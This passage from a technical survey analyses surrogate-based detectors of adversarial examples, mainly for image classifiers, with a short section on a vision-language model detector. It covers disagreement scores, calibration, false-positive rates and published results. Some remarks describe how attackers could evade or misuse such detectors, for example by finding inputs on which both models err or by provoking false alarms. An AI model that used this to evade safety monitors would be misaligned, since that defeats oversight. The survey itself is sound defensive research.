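| Near a tie | (0.48, 0.52, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | Yes | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, g also fooled | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) | No | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial, g sure of the cat | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | Yes | 1.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

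f labels the ordinary adversarial example "dog". The L1 distance is |0.05 − 0.60| + |0.90 − 0.30| + |0.05 − 0.10| = 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.20. Since g gives "dog" a probability of 0.30, PID's score is 0.70. Every score separates this image from the ordinary clean one, but Confidence Drop does so only narrowly, since its threshold would have to lie between 0.60 and 0.70.

In the near-tie, the models almost agree but their labels differ. Prediction Deviation flags the image because the labels differ, while Distance Deviation does not, because the L1 distance of 0.14 is well below the 0.50 of the ordinary clean image. The flag is a false alarm if nobody has altered the picture and f just got it wrong, but it is correct if an attacker has nudged the picture just over f's class boundary. The two models' outputs could be the same in both situations, so no score computed from those outputs can tell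 them apart.

When the attack also fools g, Prediction Deviation misses it. Confidence Drop does best in this case because g's top probability, 0.45, is the lowest in the table. PID gives this attack and the near-tie the same score, 0.55, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the near-tie. When g gives the cat a high probability, Confidence Drop doesn't flag the image, because g's top probability is higher than it was on the clean image. All the other scores reach their highest values in this case.

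With three classes, the L1 distance over the top three is the same as the distance over all classes. With n = 2, the score can leave out the class that g prefers. In the ordinary adversarial example, "dog" is f's top class, and "cat" and "horse" tie for second place at 0.05. If the detector takes "cat" as the second class, the score is 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. If it takes "horse", the score is only 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, because the comparison omits "cat", which is g's top class. Exact ties are rare, but an attack that pushes the true class far down f's ranking has the same effect.

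### How f's confidence changes the result

Han and colleagues compared the four scores on CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer as g and n = 3. The averages cover their ten attack settings:

| Score | AUC, normally trained f | AUC, adversarially trained f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − g_y(x) | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| f_y(x) − g_y(x) | 98.58% | 96.74% |
| L1 distance over the top 3 classes | 98.75% | 77.76% |
| L1 distance over all classes | 98.96% | 78.94% |

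The choice of disagreement score hardly matters when f is trained normally, because normally trained networks tend to put nearly all their probability on one class. If f_y(x) is close to 1, then f_y(x) − g_y(x) is close to 1 − g_y(x). The L1 distance over all classes is close to 2(1 − g_y(x)), since f assigns about 1 − g_y(x) more probability than g to its predicted class, y, and g assigns the same amount more in total to the other classes. These scores therefore rank the inputs in nearly the same order, and the AUC depends only on that order.

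Adversarial training makes f less confident on both clean images and adversarial examples. According to Han and colleagues, this increases the difference between f's and g's probabilities on clean images and reduces it on adversarial examples, especially weak ones where f gives the wrong label only a modest probability. In an invented example, f = (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) and g = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on a clean image of a cat, so the labels agree but the L1 distance is 0.86. On an adversarial image of a cat, f = (0.38, 0.42, 0.20) and g = (0.80, 0.12, 0.08), so the labels differ but the L1 distance is 0.84. The L1 distance therefore ranks the clean image as more suspicious, whereas 1 − g_y(x) is 0.02 for the clean image and 0.88 for the adversarial one.

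The same numbers help explain why f_y(x) − g_y(x) lost only about two points when the L1 scores lost about twenty. This difference is −0.43 for the clean image and 0.30 for the adversarial one. It is negative whenever g has more confidence in f's label than f does, as on the clean image, but the L1 distance ignores the sign and counts that extra confidence as disagreement.

The results for single attacks fit this account. With the adversarially trained f, the L1 distance over all classes had an AUC of 91.2% against PGD at 8/255 but only 66.1% at 1/255, where the attack barely moves the input across f's decision boundary. Against VNI-FGSM, the attack prepared on another network, the AUC was 52.1% for the distance over all classes and 45.7% for the distance over the top three, no better than guessing.

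Including f's confidence helps slightly against some attacks when f is normally trained. Against PGD at 8/255, f_y(x) − g_y(x) had an AUC of 98.80%, compared with 98.54% for 1 − g_y(x), and it also did slightly better against VNI-FGSM and the stronger version of AutoAttack. PGD leaves f highly confident, which is itself weak evidence of an attack. But against the Triangle Attack, the AUC of f_y(x) − g_y(x) fell to 96.70%, while 1 − g_y(x) reached 99.85%. The Triangle Attack uses only f's labels and searches for a small change, so it tends to finish near the boundary, where f's confidence is low. The largest gain from including f's confidence was about 0.3 points, and the largest loss with the normally trained f was over 3 points.

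This makes 1 − g_y(x) the sensible default when g resembles the surrogate in this test. The score also needs only a label from f, so the defender can use it even if f is a commercial service that doesn't return probabilities. However, the comparison used only one surrogate, which was very accurate. If g were often unsure about clean images, 1 − g_y(x) would be high for many of them, and the formula would not correct for this. That could happen with Feldsar and colleagues' shallow surrogates, and the scores might well rank differently for them.

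### Votes among surrogates

When Feldsar and colleagues combine several surrogates, each applies its own threshold, and the detector flags the input if at least n of them vote to do so. With n = 1, a single vote is enough, and with n equal to the number of surrogates, the vote must be unanimous.

The value of n has a large effect when the surrogates make their mistakes independently. Suppose three surrogates each flag 5% of clean inputs and 80% of adversarial examples:

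| Votes needed | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 51.2% |

On these figures, requiring two votes gives a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate than using any one surrogate. Real surrogates share many of their mistakes, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the others, and this reduces both the benefits and the drawbacks of combining them. For Distance Deviation on CIFAR-10, Feldsar and colleagues ended up with two surrogates, logistic regression and a support vector machine, and n = 1. They had set each to flag about 5% of clean training images. If the mistakes had been independent, the pair would have had a false-positive rate of about 9.8%, but the rate on the test images was 5.9%, which suggests that the two mostly flagged the same clean images.

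Their MNIST detector shows that surrogates can have unequal influence on the vote. For Distance Deviation it combines a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, with thresholds of 1.94, 0.77 and 0.93, and it requires two votes to flag an image. If all three surrogates were at a distance of 1.20 from f, as in the ordinary adversarial example above, k-nearest neighbours and the support vector machine would vote to flag the image and the tree would not, so the image would be flagged. At a distance of 0.85, only k-nearest neighbours would vote, and the image would pass. The tree contributes little because it votes only when it and f predict different classes with near certainty. Its threshold has to be that high because the two disagree that strongly on about one in twenty clean training images.

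### Label and confidence checks together

In the last two rows of the worked example, Prediction Deviation and Confidence Drop each catch the attack that the other misses, which suggests combining them. Feldsar and colleagues tested this pair on MNIST by adding a confidence check to a label check, using the same two surrogates for both. The detection rate rose or stayed level for every attack, and the false-positive rate rose from 2.45% to 5.76%, as one would expect if either check alone can flag an input.

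On CIFAR-10, the two checks failed on different attacks. The confidence check caught all the PGD examples at a limit of 0.2, and the label check missed most of them. Against Carlini–Wagner, which makes a much smaller change, the label check caught 84% and the confidence check 54%. Together, the checks caught all of these PGD examples and 85% of the Carlini–Wagner ones, with a false-positive rate of 4.71%.

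The combined false alarms from two checks also have to stay within the same limit. To keep the rate near 5% on CIFAR-10, Feldsar and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold from about 75% to 59% for logistic regression and from about 52% to 38% for the support vector machine. A surrogate's confidence then had to be much lower to trigger a warning.

The paper recommends either the combination or Confidence Drop alone, but its results give only mixed support for the combination. On CIFAR-10, the combination had the best score of the paper's methods when detection was weighed against false positives, with 94.65 compared to 92.09 for Distance Deviation. On MNIST it scored 93.92, below the plain label check's 95.56, and on Fashion-MNIST it scored slightly below both Distance Deviation and Confidence Drop. The combination seems most useful when the surrogates are weak or closely tied to f,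 as they were on CIFAR-10, where they took f's activations as input.

### Comparing transcripts of speech

A speech recogniser returns a sentence, so it has no fixed list of classes and usually no probability for every possible output. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng et al., 2019) compares the transcripts that several recognisers produce from the same recording. In multiversion programming, developers have separate teams write the same program and compare the results, on the assumption that the versions will rarely fail in the same way.

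A strict label check would not work here, because two good recognisers often differ by a word or an ending on clean speech. The comparison has to measure how similar the sentences are. One simple measure is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one transcript into the other. Suppose a person says "turn on the kitchen light" and one recogniser returns "lights" instead of "light", while another returns the correct words. The two transcripts are one change apart. Now suppose an attacker alters the recording so that the protected recogniser returns "unlock the front door", while the other still returns the original words. These transcripts are four changes apart. A threshold between one and four changes separates the two cases.

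The method may suit speech better than images in one respect. With only ten classes, an image surrogate g can choose the same wrong label as the attacked model by chance, but two speech recognisers are very unlikely to produce the same wrong sentence unless the attack has steered both towards it. However, noise, accents and unusual names can make the recognisers' transcripts of a clean recording differ widely.

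### A trained detector for tables

In tabular data, each input is a row of attributes, such as a loan applicant's income, age and credit score. Here the surrogate's output may be less useful than how the surrogate reached it. *Detecting and Isolating Adversarial Attacks Using Characteristics of the Surrogate Model Framework* (Biczyk and Wawrowski, 2023) uses a surrogate to find training records similar to the input and derives eight measurements, called diagnostic attributes, from them. Another classifier learns to recognise attacks from these measurements.

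The surrogate imitates f's predictions with 2,500 approximate reducts. A reduct is a small set of attributes that carries nearly as much information about f's decisions as all the attributes do. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* (2025), which extends the method, gives the example of a loan model for which income and credit score are enough. An input's neighbourhood consists of all the training records that match it on every attribute of at least one reduct. Biczyk and Wawrowski accept a surrogate only if its agreement with f, corrected for chance, is above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

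The diagnostic attributes include the size of the neighbourhood and the uncertainty of the prediction. Uncertainty is 0 if all the probability is on one class and 1 if it is spread evenly. Others measure how consistent and how varied the labels in the neighbourhood are. One of them, prediction consistency, is the share of neighbours whose true label equals the label f gives the input. This is almost the same as g_y(x) in PID, with the neighbourhood used as g. If f's label is "approve" and only 20% of similar past applicants got approval, the consistency is 0.20 and the disagreement score, 1 minus the consistency, is 0.80.

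Biczyk and Wawrowski, however, classify whole test sets rather than single rows. They run an attack on a test set of at least 100 records and summarise each of eight diagnostic attributes by seven statistics, such as the mean, median and range, which gives 56 numbers. They add the number of records, the number of classes and f's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy averaged over the classes. A random forest or XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees, then uses these 59 numbers to predict whether an attack has taken place.

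The published example rows for Biczyk and Wawrowski's data include a dataset about customers who cancel a service, with 1,000 test records and a linear model as f. The average neighbourhood contained 58 training records before any attack and fewer than 10 after HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only f's labels. But in a dataset of chemical compounds, also with a linear model, PermuteAttack, which swaps attribute values for others in the permitted range, barely changed the average, from 265 to 264. The fall in f's balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.36 was a far more obvious sign of that attack.

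The 2023 experiments covered 22 datasets, three kinds of f and three attacks. Biczyk and Wawrowski report the detector's own balanced accuracy, in this case the average of the detection rate and the share of unattacked cases that it correctly passes:

| Test | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.911 | 0.956 |
| Attack absent from training | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| Dataset absent from training | 0.902 | 0.952 |
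| Kind of f absent from training | 0.936 | 0.916 |

The results include no separate false-positive rate, but a balanced accuracy of 0.956 means that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms add up to about 9%. The false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 9%. The estimate is also rough, because 22 datasets and three models provide only 66 unattacked cases, so one extra false alarm raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points.

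The 2025 study, *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, kept the 22 datasets but used four kinds of f, including a neural network, and seven attacks, among them FGSM, BIM and PGD. The detector's balanced accuracy was above 0.94 and it missed between 2% and 10% of attacks, so its false-positive rate was about 10% or less. Between 97% and 99% of alarms were correct, but there were seven attacked cases for every unattacked one, so 87.5% of alarms would have been correct even if the detector had flagged everything.

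The larger problem is that the detector depends on true labels. In both studies its most important input was f's balanced accuracy on the data under examination, which can't be calculated without them. An operator who had those labels could see the accuracy collapse without building a surrogate. The 2025 study addresses part of this problem. Because an attacker who alters only a few records hardly changes the overall accuracy, it trained detectors without that input and reported that they were good enough for practical use. This removes only some of the dependence on true labels, since two of the eight diagnostic attributes compare the input's own true label with its neighbourhood. One of these ranked second, after balanced accuracy, in both types of detector in the 2025 study.

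Detecting an attack on a whole test set is also easier than the task image detectors face. An attack on all 1,000 records shifts the averages, but one altered loan application among 1,000 would hardly change them. The tabular results therefore don't show how well the method would detect a single adversarial example, and they aren't comparable with PID's AUC.

One rule in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* applies to single records and doesn't need the true label of the record being examined. It flags an input if uncertainty is below 0.23 and prediction consistency is below 0.35, meaning that the prediction is fairly certain but f's label matches the labels of few similar records. Low uncertainty counts towards an alarm here and against one in Confidence Drop, because the two methods look for different signs of an attack. Confidence Drop looks for inputs that leave the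 surrogate uncertain, while the tabular rule looks for confident predictions that disagree with the known labels of similar records.

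## Setting the threshold and counting false positives

Prediction Deviation, the label check, has no threshold, so the operator can't make it stricter or more lenient. Feldsar and colleagues warn that it may therefore flag many clean inputs. The number it flags depends on which mistakes the two models make, but their accuracies alone give a lower and an upper limit.

### Limits on disagreement

Suppose f misclassifies a share e_f of clean inputs and g a share e_g. Let b be the share that both misclassify, and let s be the part of b on which they give the same wrong label. The labels differ in three cases: only f is wrong (e_f − b), only g is wrong (e_g − b), or both are wrong in different ways (b − s). Adding these gives the rate of disagreement, r:

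r = (e_f − b) + (e_g − b) + (b − s) = e_f + e_g − b − s

Neither b nor s can be negative, so r is at most the sum of the error rates. Neither can exceed the smaller error rate, so r is at least the difference between the two:

|e_f − e_g| ≤ r ≤ e_f + e_g

The CIFAR-10 models of Han and colleagues have accuracies of 92.21% (f, normally trained), 74.19% (f, adversarially trained) and 98.35% (g, the vision transformer). On the 10,000 test images, a label check would give the following counts:

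| Clean CIFAR-10 test images | Normally trained f | Adversarially trained f |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by f | 779 | 2,581 |
| Misclassified by g | 165 | 165 |
| Flagged, whole test set | 614 to 944 (6.1% to 9.4%) | 2,416 to 2,746 (24.2% to 27.5%) |
| Flagged, among images f gets right | At most 165 (1.8%) | At most 165 (2.2%) |
| Flagged, among images f gets wrong | At least 614 (79%) | At least 2,416 (94%) |

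With the normally trained f, the two models would both misclassify only about 13 images if they made their mistakes independently, and their disagreement would be close to the upper limit. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the true disagreement is probably lower.

The same lower limits apply to PID, because with any threshold below 0.5 it flags every input that the label check flags. It would therefore flag at least 6.1% of the whole clean test set when f is trained normally, and at least 24.2% when f is trained adversarially.

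### Alarms on f's own mistakes

Most of the clean images that a label check flags are ones that f has misclassified, although they still count as false positives by the usual definition. The misclassified share is at least 82% with the normally trained f and at least 93% with the adversarially trained f.

Whether that definition suits the operator depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system refuses to classify the input or passes it to a person, an alarm on a misclassified image prevents an error, and the cause of the error hardly matters. If the operator uses alarms to find and exclude malicious clients, the same alarm casts suspicion on someone who sent an ordinary photograph. An evaluation could serve both kinds of operator by giving two rates, one for all clean inputs and one for the clean inputs that f classifies correctly. In the example above, the first rate is at least 24.2%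 and the second is at most 2.2% for the same pair of models, so a single figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rate it is.

PID's published AUC probably corresponds to the lower rate. Han and colleagues attack only the CIFAR-10 test images that f classifies correctly, and for ImageNet they draw one correctly classified image from each of the 1,000 classes. They don't explicitly say that the clean CIFAR-10 images in the AUC come from the same selection, but the results are hard to explain otherwise. When f misclassifies a clean image, the transformer usually gives the right label, just as in a successful attack. If such images score about as high as adversarial examples, each would outrank a random adversarial example half the time. For the adversarially trained f, they would make up at least 24.2% of the clean images, so the AUC could not be much above 88%, but Han and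 colleagues report 99.30%. For the normally trained f, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 97%, and they report 99.29%.

Evaluations commonly leave out images that f already gets wrong, with good reason, since an attack on such an image proves nothing. But a system in use receives those images too. Suppose the operator sets PID's threshold to flag 5% of all clean images, and f's ordinary mistakes score like adversarial examples. The detector would then catch at most about 81% of attacks on the normally trained f (5% divided by f's 6.14% error rate) and at most about 21% on the adversarially trained f. These are rough estimates, because mistakes and adversarial examples may well score differently. They do suggest that the detector would be much less usable with the adversarially trained f, even though PID's AUCs for the two versions are nearly identical.

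### Calibrating on clean inputs

A graded score lets the operator choose the false-positive rate. Han and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the scores of clean inputs, at a fixed rate such as 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect clean inputs that neither model has trained on, from the same source as the inputs the system will receive.
2. Run f and g on each input and compute the disagreement score.
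3. Sort the scores and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 1,000 inputs this is the 950th score from the bottom, which leaves 50 above it.
4. In use, flag every input whose score is above the threshold.

For a score where low values are suspicious, such as g's confidence in Confidence Drop, the operator sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of scores on clean images and flags anything below it. This requires no adversarial examples, so the threshold doesn't depend on a guess about the attack, but the operator can't also choose the detection rate. Han and colleagues note that CLIP's lower accuracy on clean images leads to more false positives. That is true at a given threshold, but calibration would adjust CLIP's threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 5%, and the detector would miss more attacks instead.

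The first step matters because a surrogate usually agrees with f more often on its own training data than on new inputs. Feldsar and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 5% of the training images, the same images on which the surrogates had learned to reproduce f's predictions. The problem is clearest with a k-nearest-neighbours surrogate, which counts each training image among that image's own neighbours. Thresholds set this way tend to flag too many clean inputs in ordinary use, although the error can be small. Feldsar and colleagues' detectors with thresholds had false-positive rates of about 4% to 7% on test images.

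Even with new inputs, the threshold depends on which clean inputs happened to be in the calibration set. The table gives the range that contains the true false-positive rate for the middle 90% of possible calibration sets, if the target is 5% and no two scores are equal:

| Clean inputs used | Inputs above the threshold | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.6% to 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.0% to 6.3% |
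| 10,000 | 500 | 4.7% to 5.4% |

A detector that combines votes from several surrogates needs to be calibrated as a whole. After setting the individual thresholds, Feldsar and colleagues chose the number of votes needed to flag an input so that the combined false positive rate was as close as possible to 5%. With three surrogates, this choice allows only three rates, which may not include one near the target. The operator can get closer by fixing the number of votes first and then moving all the individual thresholds together until the combined detector flags 5% of the calibration inputs. If one vote is enough to flag an input, a cruder method is to divide the 5% among the surrogates. For example, if each of two surrogates flags 2.5% of clean inputs, the pair can't flag more than 5%, however their mistakes overlap.

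### A recent detector with a clean-data threshold

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this kind of calibration for a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Its detector, SAEgis, adds a sparse autoencoder instead of a surrogate that classifies the input a second time. The autoencoder is a small network that describes the model's internal activity in terms of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. The developers compare 800 clean and 100 adversarial images and pick the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacks. An input's score is the number of these features that are active, averaged over the parts of the image.

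The threshold comes from 100 other clean images and a target false positive rate of 2%, so setting it requires only clean data, although choosing the features requires some attacks. The version that combines three layers of the model averages their scores and calibrates the average, which avoids the difficulty with whole votes.

By construction, the detector flags at most 2% of the 100 calibration images, but the procedure doesn't ensure this limit for all clean inputs, although the paper says it does. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the 100 calibration scores, which is the third-highest score. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3 in 101 chance, about 3.0%, of scoring above the threshold. The rate also varies widely between calibration sets, from about 0.8% to 6.2% for the middle 90% of sets.

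The published results agree with this. Each test used 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the detection rate together give the number of false alarms. When the calibration and test images came from the same collection, the three-layer version flagged 0 to 5 of the 100 clean images.

### Conformal p-values

A small correction turns calibration into a procedure with an exact guarantee. Instead of comparing the new score with a percentile, the detector gives each input a conformal p-value. If the calibration set has n clean inputs with scores s₁ to s_n, and the new input has score t, then

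p = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least t) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is no larger than the target rate α. A clean input from the same source is no more likely to rank high than any calibration input, so the chance that its p-value is α or less is at most α. With 100 calibration images and a target of 2%, the rule flags only inputs that score above the second-highest calibration image. The expected false-positive rate is 2 in 101, just under 2%. For SAEgis, this would mean raising the threshold by one place in the ranking of calibration scores.

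The guarantee on the false-positive rate is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the set actually drawn can give a higher rate. It also covers only clean inputs, so a detector with a useless score would satisfy it while missing nearly every attack. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). No input can get below about 1% with 100 images, and an operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 to flag anything.

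### When clean inputs change

Every form of calibration assumes that future clean inputs resemble the calibration inputs. A new camera, different lighting or a new group of users can break this assumption without any attack. Both models are likely to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and the upper limit on their disagreement rises with the sum of their error rates.

In one test, SAEgis chose the features and set the threshold on everyday photographs, then ran the detector on medical images. The single-layer version caught 92 of the 100 adversarial images with a precision of 69.1%, which implies that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 clean ones. With features and a threshold from medical images, the same version flagged only one. Averaging three layers reduced the 41 false positives to about 13. When the features and threshold came from medical images and the detector ran on a general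 collection, the three-layer version flagged up to 22 of 100 clean images.

A simpler detector in the same study fared much worse. It compares the model's internal activity with the averages for clean and adversarial images. After calibration on medical images, it flagged all 100 everyday photographs in two of the three attack tests. An operator would at least notice this failure, because every input would cause an alarm.

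A change of images can also leave the threshold too high. For a different attack, the developers again moved from everyday photographs to medical images, but this time the features they had chosen were less active on the new images. The detector raised only about one false alarm in 100 but caught 66 of the 100 adversarial images, compared with 79 after calibration on medical images. An operator who watched only the number of alarms would not notice that the detector was missing more attacks.

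The natural remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs, but these may include unnoticed attacks. Suppose 1% of the new calibration inputs are adversarial and all of them score higher than the clean ones. A threshold set to flag 5% of the calibration inputs would still catch similar attacks, but one set to flag 0.1% would fall within the range of the attacks' scores and miss about nine in ten of them. Calibrating for such a low false positive rate therefore requires inputs that someone has checked for attacks.

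Calibration also does not protect against false alarms that an attacker provokes on purpose. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) caused such alarms in three detectors of altered text while the classifiers kept giving correct labels.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 5% may sound low, but its effect depends on how many of the inputs are attacks. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a successful adversarial example and the detector catches 90% of these. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 90. There are also 99,900 clean inputs, and at 5% it flags 4,995 of them. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. The table shows what happens at other rates if detection stays at 90%:

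| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must fall from the usual 5% to about 0.09%. If the detector caught every attack but still flagged 5% of clean inputs, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

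The frequency of one attack in 1,000 inputs is an assumption, and other systems will have other frequencies. Among the uncertain cases that NIST describes from a commercial phishing detector, about one in 46 was adversarial. At that frequency, with 90% detection and 5% false positives, about 29% of alarms would be real, which an analyst could probably work with. Attacks are much more frequent in most experiments, which usually use equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. The three-layer SAEgis had an average precision of 97.7% when calibration and test images came from the same collection. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 4%.

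AUC doesn't show how a detector would perform at a false-positive rate of 0.09%, because it averages over all rates from 0 to 100%, and those below 0.09% make up less than a thousandth of that range. PID, for example, has an average AUC of 99.29% on CIFAR-10. A detector with that AUC could score 0.71% of clean inputs above every adversarial example and the rest below, in which case it would catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.09%. Another detector with the same AUC could score 99.29% of adversarial examples above every clean input and the rest below, and it would catch 99.29% of attacks with no false positives.

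A detection rate measured at 5% false positives doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at 0.09%. To get from 5% to 0.09%, the operator has to raise the threshold until nearly all the clean inputs that used to cause alarms pass. The models f and g disagree on these inputs, sometimes with great confidence, and many adversarial examples may have the same scores. How many attacks the detector would still catch depends on the few highest clean scores, and a result at 5% gives almost no information about those.

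Measuring low false positive rates takes a lot of data. With conformal p-values, the operator needs at least 1,111 clean inputs before a detector with a target false positive rate of 0.09% can raise any alarm. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest clean score, so a single unusual image could determine it. The CIFAR-10 test set, with 10,000 images, would leave only nine above the threshold. With 100,000 clean inputs there would be 90, typically enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its value.

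Conformal p-values also let an operator directly control the share of alarms that are false when inputs arrive in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests, sorts the p-values of all m inputs in ascending order, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k inputs. On average, at most a share q of the alarms are false, provided the clean inputs still resemble the calibration inputs. Rare attacks remain difficult to detect this way. For 100,000 inputs, 180 alarms and q = 50%, the cut-off is 180 × 0.5 / 100,000, which is again 0.09%. If the detector can't separate attacks from clean inputs at that level, the procedure will raise few alarms or none.

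### A score that hides false alarms

Feldsar and colleagues compare detectors by a single number, the harmonic rate, which combines the detection rate with the share of clean inputs that the detector leaves alone. If d is the detection rate and c is 100 minus the false-positive rate, both in per cent, then

h = (1 + β²) · d · c / (β² · d + c)

The formula follows the F-score, a common classification measure. A higher β gives more weight to false positives. Feldsar and colleagues set it to 1.5 because some of their surrogates caught many attacks only by also flagging many clean inputs. They also report the score with β = 1.

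With β = 1.5, the weight on false positives is still small. At 90% detection, the harmonic rate is 96.0 if the detector flags 1% of clean inputs, 93.4 if it flags 5%, and 90.0 if it flags 10%. Ten times as many false alarms therefore lower the rate by six points. The rate also changes little below 1%, where alarms start to become useful for rare attacks. Reducing false positives from 1% to 0.09% raises the harmonic rate only from 96.0 to 96.6, but in the example with one attack per 1,000 inputs, it raises the share of alarms that are real attacks from 8% to 50%. With β = 1, false positives have even less weight, and going from 1% to 10% lowers the rate by only 4.3 points.

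The underlying problem is that the harmonic rate does not depend on how common attacks are. When d and c are about equal, adding one percentage point of false positives lowers the rate as much as losing 2.25 points of detection. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then in 100,000 inputs a point of false positives is 999 false alarms and a point of detection is one attack. One missed attack therefore lowers the harmonic rate about as much as 444 false alarms.

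That may be the right ratio for some systems. Feldsar and colleagues argue that a false alarm might only inconvenience a legitimate user, whereas a missed attack could let in somebody unauthorised, and that the balance depends on the use. An operator would do better to state the ratio and compare thresholds by the total harm from both errors. For example, a detector might catch 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 90% at 5%. With one attack in 1,000 inputs, the lower threshold catches 10 more attacks per 100,000 inputs and causes 3,996 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing only if a missed attack is at least as bad as about 400 false alarms. The harmonic rate favours the lower threshold, by 93.4 to 92.3, however bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm.

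### A guarantee based on disagreement

Calibration can limit false positives, but it gives no guarantee about attacks. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) proves limits on both errors and false positives for a method that uses disagreement between classifiers. Unlike a surrogate detector, this method chooses the additional classifiers after receiving the inputs to be examined.

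The method starts with labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any number of which an attacker may have replaced. It fits a classifier h to the training data, then searches the same class of functions for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no classifier of this kind disagrees with h on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

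Suppose every input is a number and the true rule labels all numbers in some interval "yes". In the training data, numbers from 2 to 5 are labeled "yes", numbers below 1 or above 6 are labeled "no", and no other numbers appear. If h uses the interval from 2 to 5, an attacker might send many inputs of 5.5, hoping that the true interval extends that far. An interval from 2 to 5.8 fits the training data equally well but labels 5.5 "yes", so the method rejects those inputs. It accepts an input of 3 because every interval that fits the data gives 3 the same label.

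The theorem bounds the share of test inputs that the method accepts and misclassifies, and the share of clean inputs that it rejects. With high probability, both are at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, with an equal number of test inputs, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The attacker can know the whole method and alter inputs by any amount, which few results on adversarial examples allow.

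The main theorem assumes that some function in the chosen class labels every input correctly, including the altered ones. It also assumes that the training data is a clean random sample from the same source as the clean test inputs, and that the defender can find the best-fitting function in the class, both for the original classifier and for each search. Finding that function can be very hard for complicated classes.

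The bound is too loose to be useful for deep networks. Their VC dimension is at least roughly as large as their number of weights, which is in the millions for a network like VGG19, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The ratio d/n is then far above 1, so the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Rare attacks are also a problem, because the bound limits errors as a share of all test inputs. If the limit is 1% and one input in 1,000 is an attack, the method could accept and misclassify every adversarial example without violating the theorem.

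The theorem does not apply to PID or Feldsar and colleagues' detectors, because they fix g before any test input arrives and do not search for a classifier that disagrees. An attacker who knows g can look for inputs on which f and g make the same mistake, and the proof does not rule out such inputs.

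## Detection and false-positive rates in the main experiments

Most published measurements of surrogate detectors on images come from two studies, Feldsar et al. (2023) and Han et al. (2025). In the experiments below, the attacker usually has full access to f but does not know a detector exists, which is the easiest case for the defender.

### Shallow surrogates on three datasets

Feldsar and colleagues used 23 attack settings. Twelve of these alter each image separately: Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA once each, and FGSM, BIM and PGD at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The other 11 turn the same attacks into universal perturbations. They leave out Carlini–Wagner, for which a single pass over the images took about four hours. For each setting, the researchers altered 1,000 images, used 300 to choose which surrogates to combine, and tested on the other 700. They set the thresholds to flag 5%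 of the clean training images.

The protected models were SimpleNet for MNIST, the much deeper DualPath_28_10 for Fashion-MNIST, and DenseNet, with an accuracy of 94.48%, for CIFAR-10. They also repeated the MNIST test with DualPath_28_10. Each cell gives the average detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate on test images:

| Data and protected model | Label check | Distance check | Confidence check |
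|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SimpleNet | 91.35% at 2.45% | 91.99% at 4.75% | 89.12% at 4.89% |
| MNIST, DualPath_28_10 | 98.47% at 3.34% | 99.28% at 5.38% | 99.39% at 4.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DualPath_28_10 | 88.93% at 6.53% | 97.87% at 5.64% | 97.77% at 5.49% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 75.52% at 4.10% | 87.93% at 5.93% | 82.32% at 7.29% |

The distance check performed best overall. On CIFAR-10, it caught about 124 more of every 1,000 successful adversarial examples than the label check, but raised about 18 more false alarms per 1,000 clean images. It also caught more attacks than the confidence check on that dataset, with fewer false alarms. On MNIST with SimpleNet, the label check looks better because it caught nearly as many attacks as the distance check with about half the false alarms.

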